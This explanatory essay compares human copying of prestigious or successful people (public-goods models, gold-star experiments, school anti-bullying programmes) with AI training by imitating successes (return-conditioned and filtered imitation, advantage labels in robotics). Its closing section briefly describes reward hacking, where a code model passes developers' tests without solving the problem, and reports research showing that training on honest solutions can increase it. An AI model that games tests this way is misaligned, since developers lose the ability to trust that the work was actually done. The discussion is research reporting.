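Prestige could also help cooperation spread, even without punishment or comparisons between groups. *The Big Man Mechanism*, by Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, takes its name from Melanesian leaders who attract followers through their skill in gardening, oratory and war. The paper's model has four steps.

1. Children learn whether to contribute by copying an adult from anywhere in the population, with a probability proportional to that adult's earnings.
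2. When they grow up, they form groups at random, each with one prestigious leader.
3. The leader acts first. Each follower copies the leader with probability *p* and otherwise does what he learned as a child.
4. Everyone receives an equal share of the pot. Followers keep the habit they copied, and the next generation of children learns from these adults.

Suppose the groups are very large, each person again has 20 coins, and contributions double in value. Half of the population, including half of the leaders, learned to contribute as children, and *p* is 80%. If the leader contributes, the 80% who copy the leader and half of the remaining 20% contribute, which makes 90% of the group. If the leader is selfish, only 10% contribute.

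| | Contributors end with | Free riders end with |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a contributing leader | 36 | 56 |
| Groups with a selfish leader | 4 | 24 |
| Average over all groups | 32.8 | 27.2 |

Free riders earn 20 more than contributors within every group, but contributors earn more on average across all groups because nine out of ten contributors are in groups where nearly everyone contributes. Children who copy adults in proportion to the adults' earnings will therefore contribute more often than their parents did.

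In large groups, cooperation spreads if *p*² × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a follower copies the leader, *b* is the total benefit of a contribution to the group, and *c* is its cost to the contributor. The chance that two followers have both copied the leader is *p*², so it measures how much contributors are grouped with other contributors. If followers copy the leader half the time, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. If the benefit is only twice the cost, followers have to copy the leader more than about 71% of the time. Small groups need less copying, partly because contributors get back more of what they give.

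Followers in the model copy selfish leaders as readily as generous ones, and prestige helps cooperation only by making groups differ from one another. The children's success bias then favours cooperation, but only because they respond to earnings across the whole population. If they copied the single highest earner, they would copy a free rider with 56 coins. They would also see free riders doing better if they copied only members of their parents' group.

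The followers also have to keep what they learned. If they obey a generous leader for a day but return to their childhood habits before the next generation copies them, cooperation cannot spread in large groups. Deference out of politeness or fear is therefore not enough. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd acknowledge that their model leaves out rivalry between would-be leaders, leaders who attract larger groups than others do, and punishment.

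They also describe a laboratory experiment in which some players received gold stars and applause, supposedly for their answers in a trivia contest but really at random. Each player with a star then played a two-person social dilemma with a player who had none. The second player to move copied the first 45% of the time when the first had the star, and 30% of the time when the first did not.

This may show that people prefer to follow someone with prestige. But it could also mean that people with stars are less willing to follow anybody, since every pair had one player with a star and one without. Pairs in which both players had stars, or neither did, would separate these explanations. Even if 45% were a fair estimate of *p*, a contribution in a large group would have to be worth about five times its cost for cooperation to spread.

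Prestige can also help if people admire generosity itself. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (Battu and Srinivasan, 2020) simulates 100 players who contribute if enough others did so in the previous round. Each player has a different threshold for how many is enough, and players copy each other's thresholds based on both earnings and prestige. Cooperation became common when players gave prestige at least as much weight as earnings and did not respond too strongly to earnings. When they were very sensitive to earnings, cooperation failed even if they were equally sensitive to prestige.

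Battu and Srinivasan assume that each contribution raises a player's prestige by one point and each refusal lowers it by one. Their result depends largely on this assumption. If people instead admired whoever was richest, regardless of how that person became rich, prestige would lead even more people to copy the free riders.

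## Do people copy the moral conduct of those they admire?

Models of prestigious leaders assume that followers copy a leader's generosity or selfishness. Researchers have tested this by raising some people's status, having them act first and checking whether others acted the same way. A follower who acts as the leader did may be copying her because he wants to resemble her or be associated with her. But he may only have learned from her what is normal in the group, or that a cause is worth supporting. The leader may also have behaved well only because she expected others to follow.

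The difference matters for values. Someone who gives because giving seems normal will probably stop when he finds that most people keep their money, and a leader who gives to attract followers will stop if nobody follows.

### When someone with high status gives first

Fundraisers often approach well-known donors first and then announce their gifts. Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, tested whether status helps explain this practice. This is the gold-star experiment that Henrich, Chudek and Boyd cite.

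Each of the eight sessions had 12 participants, six of whom received stars. In half the sessions, the stars went to those who gave the highest numerical answers to the last question of a trivia quiz, and in the other half to those who gave the lowest. One by one, the six walked to the front to collect a shiny black folder and a ribbon to wear. The other six got yellow folders and sat at the back.

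Over 12 rounds, each player with a star was paired with players who had none. Both players in a pair could keep a dollar or contribute it, and each dollar contributed gave both players 75 cents. If both contributed, each ended with $1.50, but a player earned 25 cents more by keeping the dollar, whatever the other player chose. The second player saw the first player's choice before deciding.

| | Player with star goes first | Player with star goes second |
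|---|---|---|
| First player contributed | 55% | 33% |
| Second player contributed if the first did | 45% | 30% |
| Second player contributed if the first did not | 6% | 5% |
| First player's average earnings | $12.80 | $12.20 |
| Second player's average earnings | $16.10 | $14.60 |

Pairs contributed 80% more when the player with the star went first. The evidence that followers copied these leaders more readily is weaker (*P* = 0.08 on a one-tailed test). In an earlier experiment with a very similar game but no stars, followers copied a contribution 33% of the time, about as often as followers with stars did here. So the leader's star probably attracted copiers, rather than the follower's star discouraging copying, although this comparison involves different participants.

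Followers' greater willingness to copy accounts for only about a quarter of the extra giving. Most of the rest came from leaders with stars, who contributed more often and so also gave followers more contributions to copy. Followers contributed in 27% of rounds when leaders had a star, compared with 13% when they had none. If followers had copied only 30% of the starred leaders' contributions, they would still have contributed in about 19% of rounds.

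The leaders may have had selfish reasons for contributing. Contributing cost a leader 25 cents and earned her 75 cents if it persuaded the follower to contribute too, so she gained on average if it raised the chance of that by more than about 33 percentage points. It raised the chance by 39 points when the leader had a star and by 25 when she didn't. A leader who cared only about money should therefore have contributed only if she had a star. Kumru and Vesterlund think leaders anticipated how followers would respond, but they infer this from what the leaders did.

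Their explanation for the followers' behaviour is that people like to be associated with someone of higher status. In their model, a follower gets this association only by contributing when the leader does, and he will do so if it is worth more than 25 cents to him. The leader dislikes the association as much as he enjoys it, so she will contribute only if it is worth less than the 50 cents she gains when both contribute instead of neither. Status therefore increases giving in the model only when the status gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

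Another possibility is that followers thought people with stars were cleverer and understood the game better. Kumru and Vesterlund reply that followers would then also have copied these leaders' refusals more, which they did not. But almost nobody contributed after any leader refused, so a star could hardly have made refusals more influential.

When the researchers asked participants about their decisions, only one mentioned the stars, although several wanted to keep their ribbons. This is consistent with the stars influencing participants without their awareness, but an open question is a weak test of that because people may not mention everything they noticed.

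In these sessions, an onlooker with a success bias would have learned something different from one with a prestige bias. Leaders with stars earned less than their followers, so someone who copied the highest earners would have learned to let others go first and to keep his own dollar.

Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, studied groups of four in which one central player could see the other three and they could see only the central player. The researchers gave this position to the player with the highest quiz score in some groups and the lowest in others. Players paid more attention to high-scoring central players and copied them more systematically. Letting players punish one another was least effective in groups with a high-scoring central player. Unlike the gold stars, this status came from a real score, so players may have copied high scorers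 because they expected them to play well. More systematic copying raises contributions only if the central player is generous.

Status can affect giving among strangers too. Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich (2017) followed a person asking for donations on trams in Cologne. Sometimes they arranged for a man to give first, and they varied how high his social status appeared. Other passengers were more likely to give after he did, especially if he seemed to have high status.

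The passengers may have concluded from his gift that the person asking was genuine. The economist Lise Vesterlund had earlier proposed that first gifts work this way when donors are unsure of a charity's quality. This can't explain the gold-star results, because those players knew exactly what a contribution was worth.

### Students who oppose bullying

*Changing climates of conflict* (2016), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow, describes an experiment in 56 New Jersey middle schools. Half of the schools ran a programme that recruited students to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict at their school.

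The researchers wanted to know whether some students, whom they called social referents, had more influence than others. They identified referents by asking students to name the people they had chosen to spend time with, in person or online, over the previous two weeks. Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) explains that referents had influence within their own smaller groups but were not necessarily the most popular students in the school. Referents therefore had their peers' attention, which is a second-order cue, but not necessarily their admiration.

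The researchers acted as "campaign managers", according to NSF, the American science funding agency. They helped the students prepare to respond to conflicts and spread their message through posters, wristbands and social media, rather than lecturing them. The students chose the problems themselves. *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, which describes an adaptation of the programme, adds that the students turned hashtag slogans into online and printed posters.

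The paper first reported a 30% fall in disciplinary reports of conflict. *Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) lowered the figure to 25%, because the researchers had divided an estimate adjusted for differences between the schools by an unadjusted average. If neither figure is adjusted, the fall is 23%. According to the copy of the correction on Princeton's website, the overall effect on these reports is also not statistically significant at the 5% level. If that copy is accurate, the evidence that the programme reduced conflict on average is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

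The evidence about who had influence comes from comparing schools by the share of referents in the participating group. The effect was stronger where that share was larger. AcaWiki's *Changing climates of conflict*, a third-party summary, reports a 60% fall in schools where 20% of participants were referents. But it also repeats the uncorrected average of 30%, so its figures should be treated with caution.

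The referents seem to have worked partly by changing what other students thought was normal. Paluck and colleagues found that the referents spread the perception that conflict was less acceptable at the school. EGAP's *Brief 05* describes a similar result from an earlier school experiment by Paluck and Shepherd, where students with more ties to referents came to see the school's norms on harassment as significantly better.

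A few well-connected people can change this perception even if nobody admires them. Suppose 10 of 100 students openly oppose bullying. If students notice all their schoolmates equally, about 10% of those they notice are opponents. If they notice each opponent five times as often as each other student, they notice opponents 50 times for every 90 times they notice someone else, or about 36% of the time. Opposing bullying then looks more than three times as common as it is. Ten well-connected bullies could make bullying look common in the same way.

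Information about norms can affect people even when no influential person delivers it. In *Differential Effects of Friendship and School Norms on Adolescents' Defending*, adolescents who learned that their friends supported defending victims of cyberbullying were more willing than a control group to comfort a victim or confront a bully in imagined situations. Those who learned the same about their school were not more willing than the control group, but the friend and school groups did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore supports the claim that norms matter, but it doesn't establish whose norms matter most.

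If referents work by changing what seems normal, the effect may not last unless students' friends change too. *Effects of Friendship Influence and Normative Pressure on Adolescent Attitudes and Behaviors* warns that a programme might create a desirable norm, but a student's friends might then draw him back to his old behaviour once he returns to class.

### Popular students as teachers

In *Empowering Adolescents to Transform Schools*, Alan and Kubilay (2024) selected more than 1,250 older students from 65 middle schools in the Turkish province of Diyarbakir, using an emotional intelligence test and how many schoolmates named them as a friend or as popular. In 32 randomly chosen schools, these "student-teachers" gave younger students weekly sessions on subjects such as the dangers of violence. In 16 of the other schools, they led activities such as mazes and colouring, and in the remaining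 17 they had no task.

In the control schools, 5.6% of the students selected in this way had a disciplinary record for serious violence or antisocial behaviour at the end of the year. The programme lowered the rate among student-teachers by 4.1 percentage points in the first year and 3.3 in the second. The effects were about as large for older students in their friendship networks. For most outcomes, the programme's effects differed significantly from those of doing mazes and colouring with younger students, so time spent with younger students cannot be the whole explanation.

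The improvements in behaviour came mainly from the student-teachers and their friends. If students mainly copied prestigious people, one might instead expect the greatest change in the younger students, who had watched the student-teachers all year. Alan and Kubilay had designed the programme around self-persuasion, the tendency of people who argue for a view to come to believe it. They meant the rehearsals to make the student-teachers slightly uncomfortable if their own behaviour did not match what they taught.

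The student-teachers' friends may have copied them, or they may have gotten into less trouble only because a friend had stopped starting fights, without changing their own values. The researchers also used a game in which students could behave antisocially for their own advantage or punish others for doing so. The friends' behavior improved in this game too, which makes the second explanation less likely.

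### When admired people set a bad example

In the same Turkish schools, popularity normally went with bad behaviour. In the control schools, students selected as student-teachers had serious disciplinary records at a rate about 4 percentage points higher than older students outside their networks, whose implied rate was roughly 1.6%. Alan and Kubilay write that popular students in such schools owe their popularity more to rebelliousness and mischief than to good marks. A younger student who copied them would learn the conduct the programme was trying to stop.

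This shows that the students who get more attention within a school can be the ones who behave worse. It does not show that younger students copy popular ones, or that bad behaviour causes popularity. Confident students might attract more friends and also be more willing to break rules.

Ajzenman studied cheating after people learned that officials had been corrupt, and his results suggest that dishonesty among officials can encourage dishonesty in other people. Admiration seems unlikely to explain this, because exposing an official's corruption should make people admire him less. People may instead conclude that corruption is normal, or that honest people lose out.

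The official's fate could help distinguish between these explanations. If people copy whoever gets ahead, they should cheat more when he keeps his money and his job, and less when he goes to prison. Children in Bandura's experiments similarly imitated a victorious attacker more than a punished one. If people mainly learn how common corruption is, they might cheat more in both cases. They would learn from a prison sentence that corruption is risky, but they could still conclude from a large enough scandal that everyone does it.

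### Do people ignore values that cost nothing to state?

Henrich (2009) proposes that people doubt claims that the speaker's own actions don't support, and this applies to moral claims too. He uses the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for actions that a person would be unlikely to take unless she held the belief she professes. A leader who praises honesty and then returns a wallet full of money sets a more credible example than one who only makes speeches.

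Suppose half the leaders who praise honesty mean it. Sincere leaders return a lost wallet nine times out of ten, and insincere ones return it once in ten. A follower who sees a leader return a wallet can then be 90% sure that the leader is sincere. But if leaders are being filmed and all of them return the wallet, the follower learns nothing about whether the leader is sincere.

By this standard, contributions in the gold-star experiment were weak displays. A leader with a star could profit by contributing, so even a selfish leader might have done so. Followers still copied 45% of these contributions. They may not have worked out the leader's incentives, or may not have cared why she gave. The school campaign in New Jersey also relied on signals that required little sacrifice, such as wristbands, though a student who publicly opposes bullying may risk losing friends.

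A vaccination campaign would be a good test of Henrich's proposal. Alatas and colleagues have studied celebrities who promoted vaccination in Indonesia. Researchers could have the same celebrities recommend a vaccine to some followers and let other followers watch them receive it. If the second group were more likely to get vaccinated, that would suggest that actions persuade people more than words do. The recommendation should also be a video of the same length, filmed at a clinic, to rule out the possibility that video is simply more memorable.

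Such a filter cannot stop the spread of harmful values that people sincerely hold, such as those of a warrior who risks his life on raids. It may also favour demanding values over undemanding ones. Someone who thinks people should leave their neighbours' religion alone can usually live by this without giving anything up, so she has few chances to show she means it.

### Do groups admire virtue itself?

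Prestige would be a better guide to good conduct if people gave it to those who behave well. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite experiments and ethnographic observations that link generosity to prestige, including experiments by Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) and Willer (2009). They note that prestigious people tend to be competent and generous, at least towards their own group.

Researchers disagree about why generosity brings prestige. Henrich and Gil-White treat it as a sign of skill, since an unskilled hunter has little meat to give away. Bai's (2016) moral virtue theory treats virtue as a separate route to status. Bai suggests that people may value generosity whether or not it shows competence, in which case an unskilled hunter who shares his only catch could also gain prestige.

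These explanations predict different things about whom people will copy. If people value generosity as a sign of skill, they should lose interest in a generous hunter once they learn that his wife caught all the meat he gave away. If they admire generosity itself, they might stop asking him about hunting but still copy how he treats others.

People may respect others for several reasons at once. Lightner and Hagen (2021), in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, asked Maasai herders in northern Tanzania what gives a person *nkanyit*, a form of respect that also connotes fear and authority. Common answers were having good moral character, helping others, caring for a large family, being knowledgeable and owning many cattle. A young herder who copies people with *nkanyit* may therefore copy someone who is generous or someone who is only rich.

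The same researchers also tested whether *nkanyit* makes people more willing to take advice. They asked 113 herders to imagine that someone with a lot of *nkanyit* had told them to take their livestock to good grazing about a day's walk away. Another 107 imagined getting the same advice from someone they knew from experience to be knowledgeable. As a test of prestige bias, the researchers had predicted that herders would trust the adviser with *nkanyit* more, but the results did not support this. The advice was about grass and water, so the experiment does not show whether herders would follow a respected person's moral example.

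When people do admire virtue, copying can bring their conduct closer to what they admire. Suppose 30% of villagers return lost property, and 80% of newcomers admire those who do and copy one of them. The other 20% copy a villager at random. In the next generation, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%, will return lost property. But if the same share of newcomers instead admire and copy men who avenge insults, revenge will rise from 30% to 86% in the same way. Copying the admired therefore spreads what the group already honours, which is good only if the group honours the right things.

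People can also seek prestige without becoming more generous. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2020) found in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* that competition for status can encourage a central player to provide benefits for a whole group. But status in their experiment came with money, so players had a financial reason to compete for it.

Making gifts visible may not increase giving either. It did not increase giving overall in an experiment by Bracha and Vesterlund, where donors cared about appearing both rich and generous. If onlookers see a medium-sized gift but not the donor's income, they can't tell whether the donor is poor and generous or rich and stingy. Donors with low incomes avoided this confusion by giving amounts so small that they were unlikely to have come from a rich person.

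## How do AI systems imitate success, and is it the same process?

Some AI systems also learn by copying what has worked. Developers record many attempts at a task, score them, and train a neural network to imitate the high-scoring ones. If this is the same process as success bias in people, it should have the same weaknesses, such as copying gamblers who won by luck.

These methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to get more of them. One run through a task is an episode, and its total reward is the return. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward each action will bring, or adjust the policy directly towards higher reward. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning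 work for offline reinforcement learning?*, note that results from such methods are sensitive to the settings used and hard to replicate. Training a network to predict recorded examples is more stable, so researchers looked for a way to turn reinforcement learning into this kind of prediction.

### Asking for a high score

The most direct way is return-conditioned imitation. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers.

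1. The developers record many episodes, good and bad.
2. They label each moment with the return that followed it.
3. They train a network to predict the robot's action from the situation and the label. Moments with the label 12 show the network what the robot did when it was about to deliver 12 more parcels.
4. They give the network a new situation and a high number, such as 20, and the robot does what the network predicts.

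Once the robot has delivered three parcels, the request drops from 20 to 17. The network predicts what the recorded robot would probably have been doing if that many deliveries had followed, rather than calculating which action is best.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning in 2019, so called because the network receives the reward as an input instead of predicting it. The Decision Transformer popularized the idea in 2021. It applied the type of network behind modern language models to a fixed set of recordings, and it took in the whole history of an episode. *RvS* (2021) puts several such methods into one framework, in which the label given to the network can be an average return or a goal the system reached, instead of a total reward.

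*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which performance matched the requested return up to about the best return in the recordings, then fell sharply when higher returns were requested.

### Keeping only the successes

In filtered imitation, the all-or-nothing version, developers discard failed attempts and train the network to imitate the rest. In a language model, an action is the choice of the next word or part of a word, and an episode is a whole answer. For example, the model writes many answers to a mathematics problem, and the developers train it further on those that reached the right result.

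*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats both methods as forms of "success conditioning" and lists many uses of it. STaR, a 2022 method, trained a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. The developers of the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 used the same strategy as one part of training.

Bayes' rule shows how imitating successes changes a policy. In some situation, let π(*a*) be the probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the chance of success after taking it, and *V* the average chance of success. A share π(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) of all attempts include the action and succeed, and a share *V* succeed in total. Among the successes, the action's share is therefore

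π′(*a*) = π(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) / *V*

Suppose a language model works through a certain kind of problem step by step 20% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It is right 90% of the time when it works step by step and 30% of the time when it guesses, which makes it right 42% of the time overall. If developers train it on only its correct answers, its probability of working step by step rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.42, or about 43%. They can then collect new answers and repeat the process.

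| Rounds of filtered imitation | Works step by step | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 2 | 69% | 72% |
| 3 | 87% | 82% |

This has the form of the replicator equation, *x′* = *x* × *f* / *f̄*, with an action's probability in place of a trait's share of the population and its chance of success in place of the trait's payoff. A network that imitates its own successes changes in the same way as a village where newcomers copy adults in proportion to what the adults earn. An action that doesn't affect success has an average chance of success, so its probability stays the same, unless, like the hunters' charm, it is more common in the attempts of more skilled demonstrators.

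An action that usually fails appears in few of the successes, so discarding the failures does not hide how often it fails. In the traders' case, by contrast, a learner compared the average earnings of those still in business.

Return-conditioned imitation follows the same formula, except that each action's probability is multiplied by how likely the requested return is after that action, relative to how likely it is on average (*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

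### How much does a round of imitation improve?

The covariance formula for the spread of traits also gives the size of the improvement. If the trait is an action's chance of success, and actions gain probability in proportion to that chance, the average chance of success rises by the variance of those chances divided by their average. In the arithmetic example, the variance is 0.0576 and the average is 0.42, so the average rises by about 14 percentage points, from 42% to 56%.

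Russo proves a general version of this result. At every point in a task, three quantities are equal: the relative improvement from imitating successes, a measure of how far the policy moves, and the variance of the actions' chances of success divided by the square of their average. In a task with many steps, this improvement measures the effect of each change of action separately, and the full gain is at least as large. A developer can therefore estimate how much a round of imitation has helped by measuring how far the policy has moved, without running the new policy.

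Russo's main theorem shows that imitating successes produces the largest estimated improvement possible within a limit on how much the policy can change. Many reinforcement learning algorithms impose such a limit at each step, because their estimate of what would be better is reliable only near the current behaviour. Here the data determine the limit, which especially restricts increases in the probability of actions that used to be rare. If the network reproduces the successful attempts exactly, its success rate cannot fall.

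But the improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, a system chooses at random between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After one round of imitating successes, it picks the better option 50.5% of the time, and its success rate goes from 50% to 50.005%. That is 1% of the gain it would get from always choosing the better option.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, repeating the process approaches the best policy that uses only actions the system already took at the start, though it may do so slowly. In Russo's two-option example, the odds in favour of the better option grow by only 2% per round, so the system would need about 230 rounds to choose that option 99% of the time. Brun and Sun see a benefit in this slowness, because the system's behaviour never changes abruptly.

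The formula allows only existing actions, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. People who copy also make mistakes and experiment, so a village can make an arrow that nobody has made before. Brun and Sun's theorem also assumes that the chances of success are known exactly. If an excellent action has a probability of one in 10,000 and the developers collect 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the action never appears. A network trained to match the recorded successes then has no example of it to imitate.

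### Asking for a reward that luck can supply

The guarantee that success will not become rarer is useful only if success is defined well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a game in which the recorded player chose among three actions at random.

| Action | Reward | Average reward | Share in the recordings | Share among episodes with a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
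| Safe choice | Always 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1 or −6, equally often | −2.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | Never exactly 1 | Negative | 1/3 | 0 |

When developers ask a network for a reward of 1, it reproduces the last column. It takes the first gamble a third of the time, so its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. The safe choice would have earned a reward of 1 every time. More recordings of the same player would not help, because the network already predicts correctly which actions preceded a reward of 1.

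The chance of the labelled event rose from 1/2 in the recordings to 5/6, as follows from Bayes' rule. The average reward was also higher than the recorded player's, which was below −0.5. But the label doesn't reflect the loss of 6, because episodes with that loss carry a different label.

The average can also fall. Suppose a network learns from the records of the 80 cautious traders and 20 gamblers described earlier, and its developers ask it to double their money. Only gamblers do that in the records, so the network gambles every time. Its chance of doubling the money rises from 2% to 10%, but its average return falls from −3% to −35%. New rounds of recording would eventually fix the problem in the three-action game, where the safe choice is also the surest way to get a reward of 1, but they would not help with the traders, because gambling is the only way to double the money.

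Developers face the same problem if they filter by score. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, of which 99 have volatile scores averaging 0.5 and one reliably scores about 0.9. With a pass mark of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. With a pass mark of 0.99, the reliable option passes only about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%. The system therefore learns faster with a moderately strict filter than with a lenient one, but a very strict filter trains it to choose volatile options over the reliable one.

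To turn graded scores into successes without this distortion, Russo suggests rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and counting each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its score. Imitating these successes raises the average score, though often more slowly than a well-chosen pass mark would.

### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues address this problem by labelling each episode with the average return for that kind of behaviour. In the three-action game, every episode in which the player takes the first gamble is labelled −2.5, even if the player won. A request for a return of 1 then matches only the safe choice.

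In longer tasks it is harder to decide which episodes show the same behaviour. Paster and colleagues train one network to sort episodes into groups and another to predict what the environment will do next. The first network must form groups that help predict the player's actions but not chance events. If it put all the lucky wins into one group, the second network could use the grouping to predict wins, and the training would penalise this. Each episode's label is then the average return of its group.

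The remedy worked in Paster and colleagues' tests. The Decision Transformer's best average reward in the three-action game was −0.02, while the same network with average-return labels got the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and the version with average-return labels scored 0.81. The results for Connect Four against an error-prone opponent are harder to interpret, because they list a score of 0.8 for the Decision Transformer in their table but write in the text that return-conditioned systems could not exceed 0.2. They also acknowledge that their method needs a fairly good model of the environment and is sensitive to its own settings.

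Most participants in McElreath and colleagues' crop experiment seemed to compare average harvests, which gives similar protection. Both methods need records of the failures. If the episodes with a reward of −6 are missing, the first gamble averages 1 and looks as good as the safe choice.

### When does asking for a high return work?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out three conditions under which return-conditioned imitation comes close to the return that developers ask for.

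- The requested return occurs often enough in the recordings, from every starting point.
- Actions have nearly the same result each time.
- The request goes down by exactly the reward received so far.

The average return falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)*H*². Here α is the smallest share, across starting points, of recorded episodes that reach the requested return, ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, and *H* is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. With ten steps, α of 10% and ε of 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If ε is 1%, the limit rises to 12 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 are available.

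The first condition is hard to meet in long tasks. If success takes ten correct choices in a row and the recorded system made each correctly half the time, only one episode in 1,024 succeeds. Methods that evaluate each action separately can learn the right choices for different steps from different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned imitation cannot, in general, combine the good parts of different episodes like this.

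Even a sensible request can leave a system well short of the best policy. In another of their examples, adapted here with round numbers, a system takes a good action 10% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. The rest of the time it takes a bad action, which succeeds 10% of the time. Because it takes the bad action so much more often, successes from each action make up 9% of all attempts, and a network that imitates the successes chooses each action half the time. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always taking the good action would raise it to 90%. A second round of imitation, using new recordings of the improved system, would make the good action nine times as likely as the bad one.

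### Labelling actions instead of episodes

Robotics researchers have recently moved from labelling returns to labelling advantages. A robot that starts with an almost folded shirt will probably finish the job whatever it does next, so a high return is weak evidence that its next movement was good. An action's advantage avoids this problem by measuring how much better the action is than what the system would normally do in the same situation.

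*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence that uses advantages. A robot attempts a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action leaves the robot sufficiently better off than this network predicted, it gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". The network that controls the robot trains on all the labelled actions, and the developers then run it with the positive label.

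Unlike filtered imitation, RECAP keeps the failures in the training data. It also reduces the influence of luck, because the second network's prediction averages over what might happen later. In the company's own tests, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour when robots folded varied laundry and made espresso, and it roughly halved their failure rate. Outside comparisons are still limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which presents a rival method, was submitted when RECAP's official code was not available to its team. The team later compared their method with part of an open-source reproduction of RECAP and concluded that neither had proved better overall.

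RECAP judges actions by their results, except that it labels every human correction as positive, on the assumption that expert operators correct mistakes well. This resembles a first-order cue, since the label depends on who acted. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, found that the assumption can be wrong for humanoid robots, which are much harder to operate remotely. Operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back when they took over. A robot trained to copy the corrections directly did worse than before and often hesitated too.

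The ROVE team instead trained their second network to estimate which parts of a correction had helped. Over three rounds of new recordings, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. On average, the method did better than filtered imitation and RECAP. The developers ran these tests themselves, on two tasks, and their method differs from RECAP in other ways, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from judging the human corrections.

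Simpler versions of advantage labelling can fail because the network ignores the label. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, trained networks with numerical labels on 20 simulated tasks. Switching the requested advantage from the 10th percentile to the 90th changed the networks' actions less than half as much as random noise did, on their measure. During training, the networks also adjusted in almost the same way whether the labels were real or random. A network can predict most actions well from the situation alone, so it may gain little from learning what the label means.

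A network that responds to the label properly can still pass over better actions. If developers ask for an advantage of 5, it avoids an action with an advantage of 8, because 8 does not match the request. To address this, Zhou and Levine compare the network's predictions for a high label and a low one, and push its actions in the direction of the difference. They report that this version, which also includes changes to the training, outperformed earlier methods on 26 simulated tasks. Their criticism applies less directly to RECAP, whose labels have only two values, so a request for "positive" does not penalise an especially good action. But two-valued labels cannot distinguish a slightly better action from a much better one, and Zhou and Levine found that a related method with two values usually did worse than theirs.

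### How similar is this to human copying?

| | People who copy success or prestige | Filtered imitation | Return or advantage labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Each learner | Developers, who define success | Developers, who define the reward and choose the request |
| What is copied? | Some or all of a person's visible traits | Every action in a successful attempt | Actions that go with the requested label |
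| Which cue? | Earnings, skill, or other people's attention | Passing a test | A return or an estimated advantage |
| Are failures seen? | Often not | Developers discard them before training | Yes, with low labels |
| What corrects errors? | Trial and error, and watching more people | New attempts and new scores | New attempts, and better estimates of average results |

The same formula describes both processes if people copy in proportion to payoffs and the network reproduces the recorded successes exactly. In practice, people often don't copy proportionally and networks learn from limited data, so the formula only approximates both.

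Filtered imitation is closest to copying everything about Big Bruce. If a robot drops a shirt, picks it up and finishes folding it, the filter keeps the whole attempt, including the drop. Advantage labels can mark the drop as bad and the recovery as good. A human learner can sometimes make the same distinction by asking Bruce why he does something, or by leaving out one of his habits to see whether it matters. A network that learns only from fixed recordings can't try leaving something out, but developers can let the system make thousands of new attempts, which averages out luck far better than watching a few hunts.

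Prestige has no close counterpart in these methods, because the training does not use how often others have copied a demonstrator. Human ratings come closest. When developers count an answer as successful because people liked it, the model learns from people's approval of the answer, not of whoever wrote it.

The biggest difference is who decides what counts as success. Villagers can learn from the people they copy which achievements to admire, so their standard can change as they copy. In the methods described here, developers set the standard before training. In the public-goods game, for example, each free rider ends with 20 more coins than the contributors in his group. A system that imitates high scorers will learn to free ride if developers score each player by his own coins, but it will learn to contribute if they score him by his group's total, because every contribution adds 20 coins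 to that total.

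## What else does an AI system learn from successful examples?

Developers decide what counts as success, but a successful attempt also contains features they did not test. A language model that imitates good answers may also learn the reasoning and habits that came with them, much as newcomers in the village learned the charm along with the hunting.

### Can honest answers teach cheating?

A model that writes computer code can sometimes pass a developer's tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that training a model only on honest solutions can increase reward hacking instead of preventing it.

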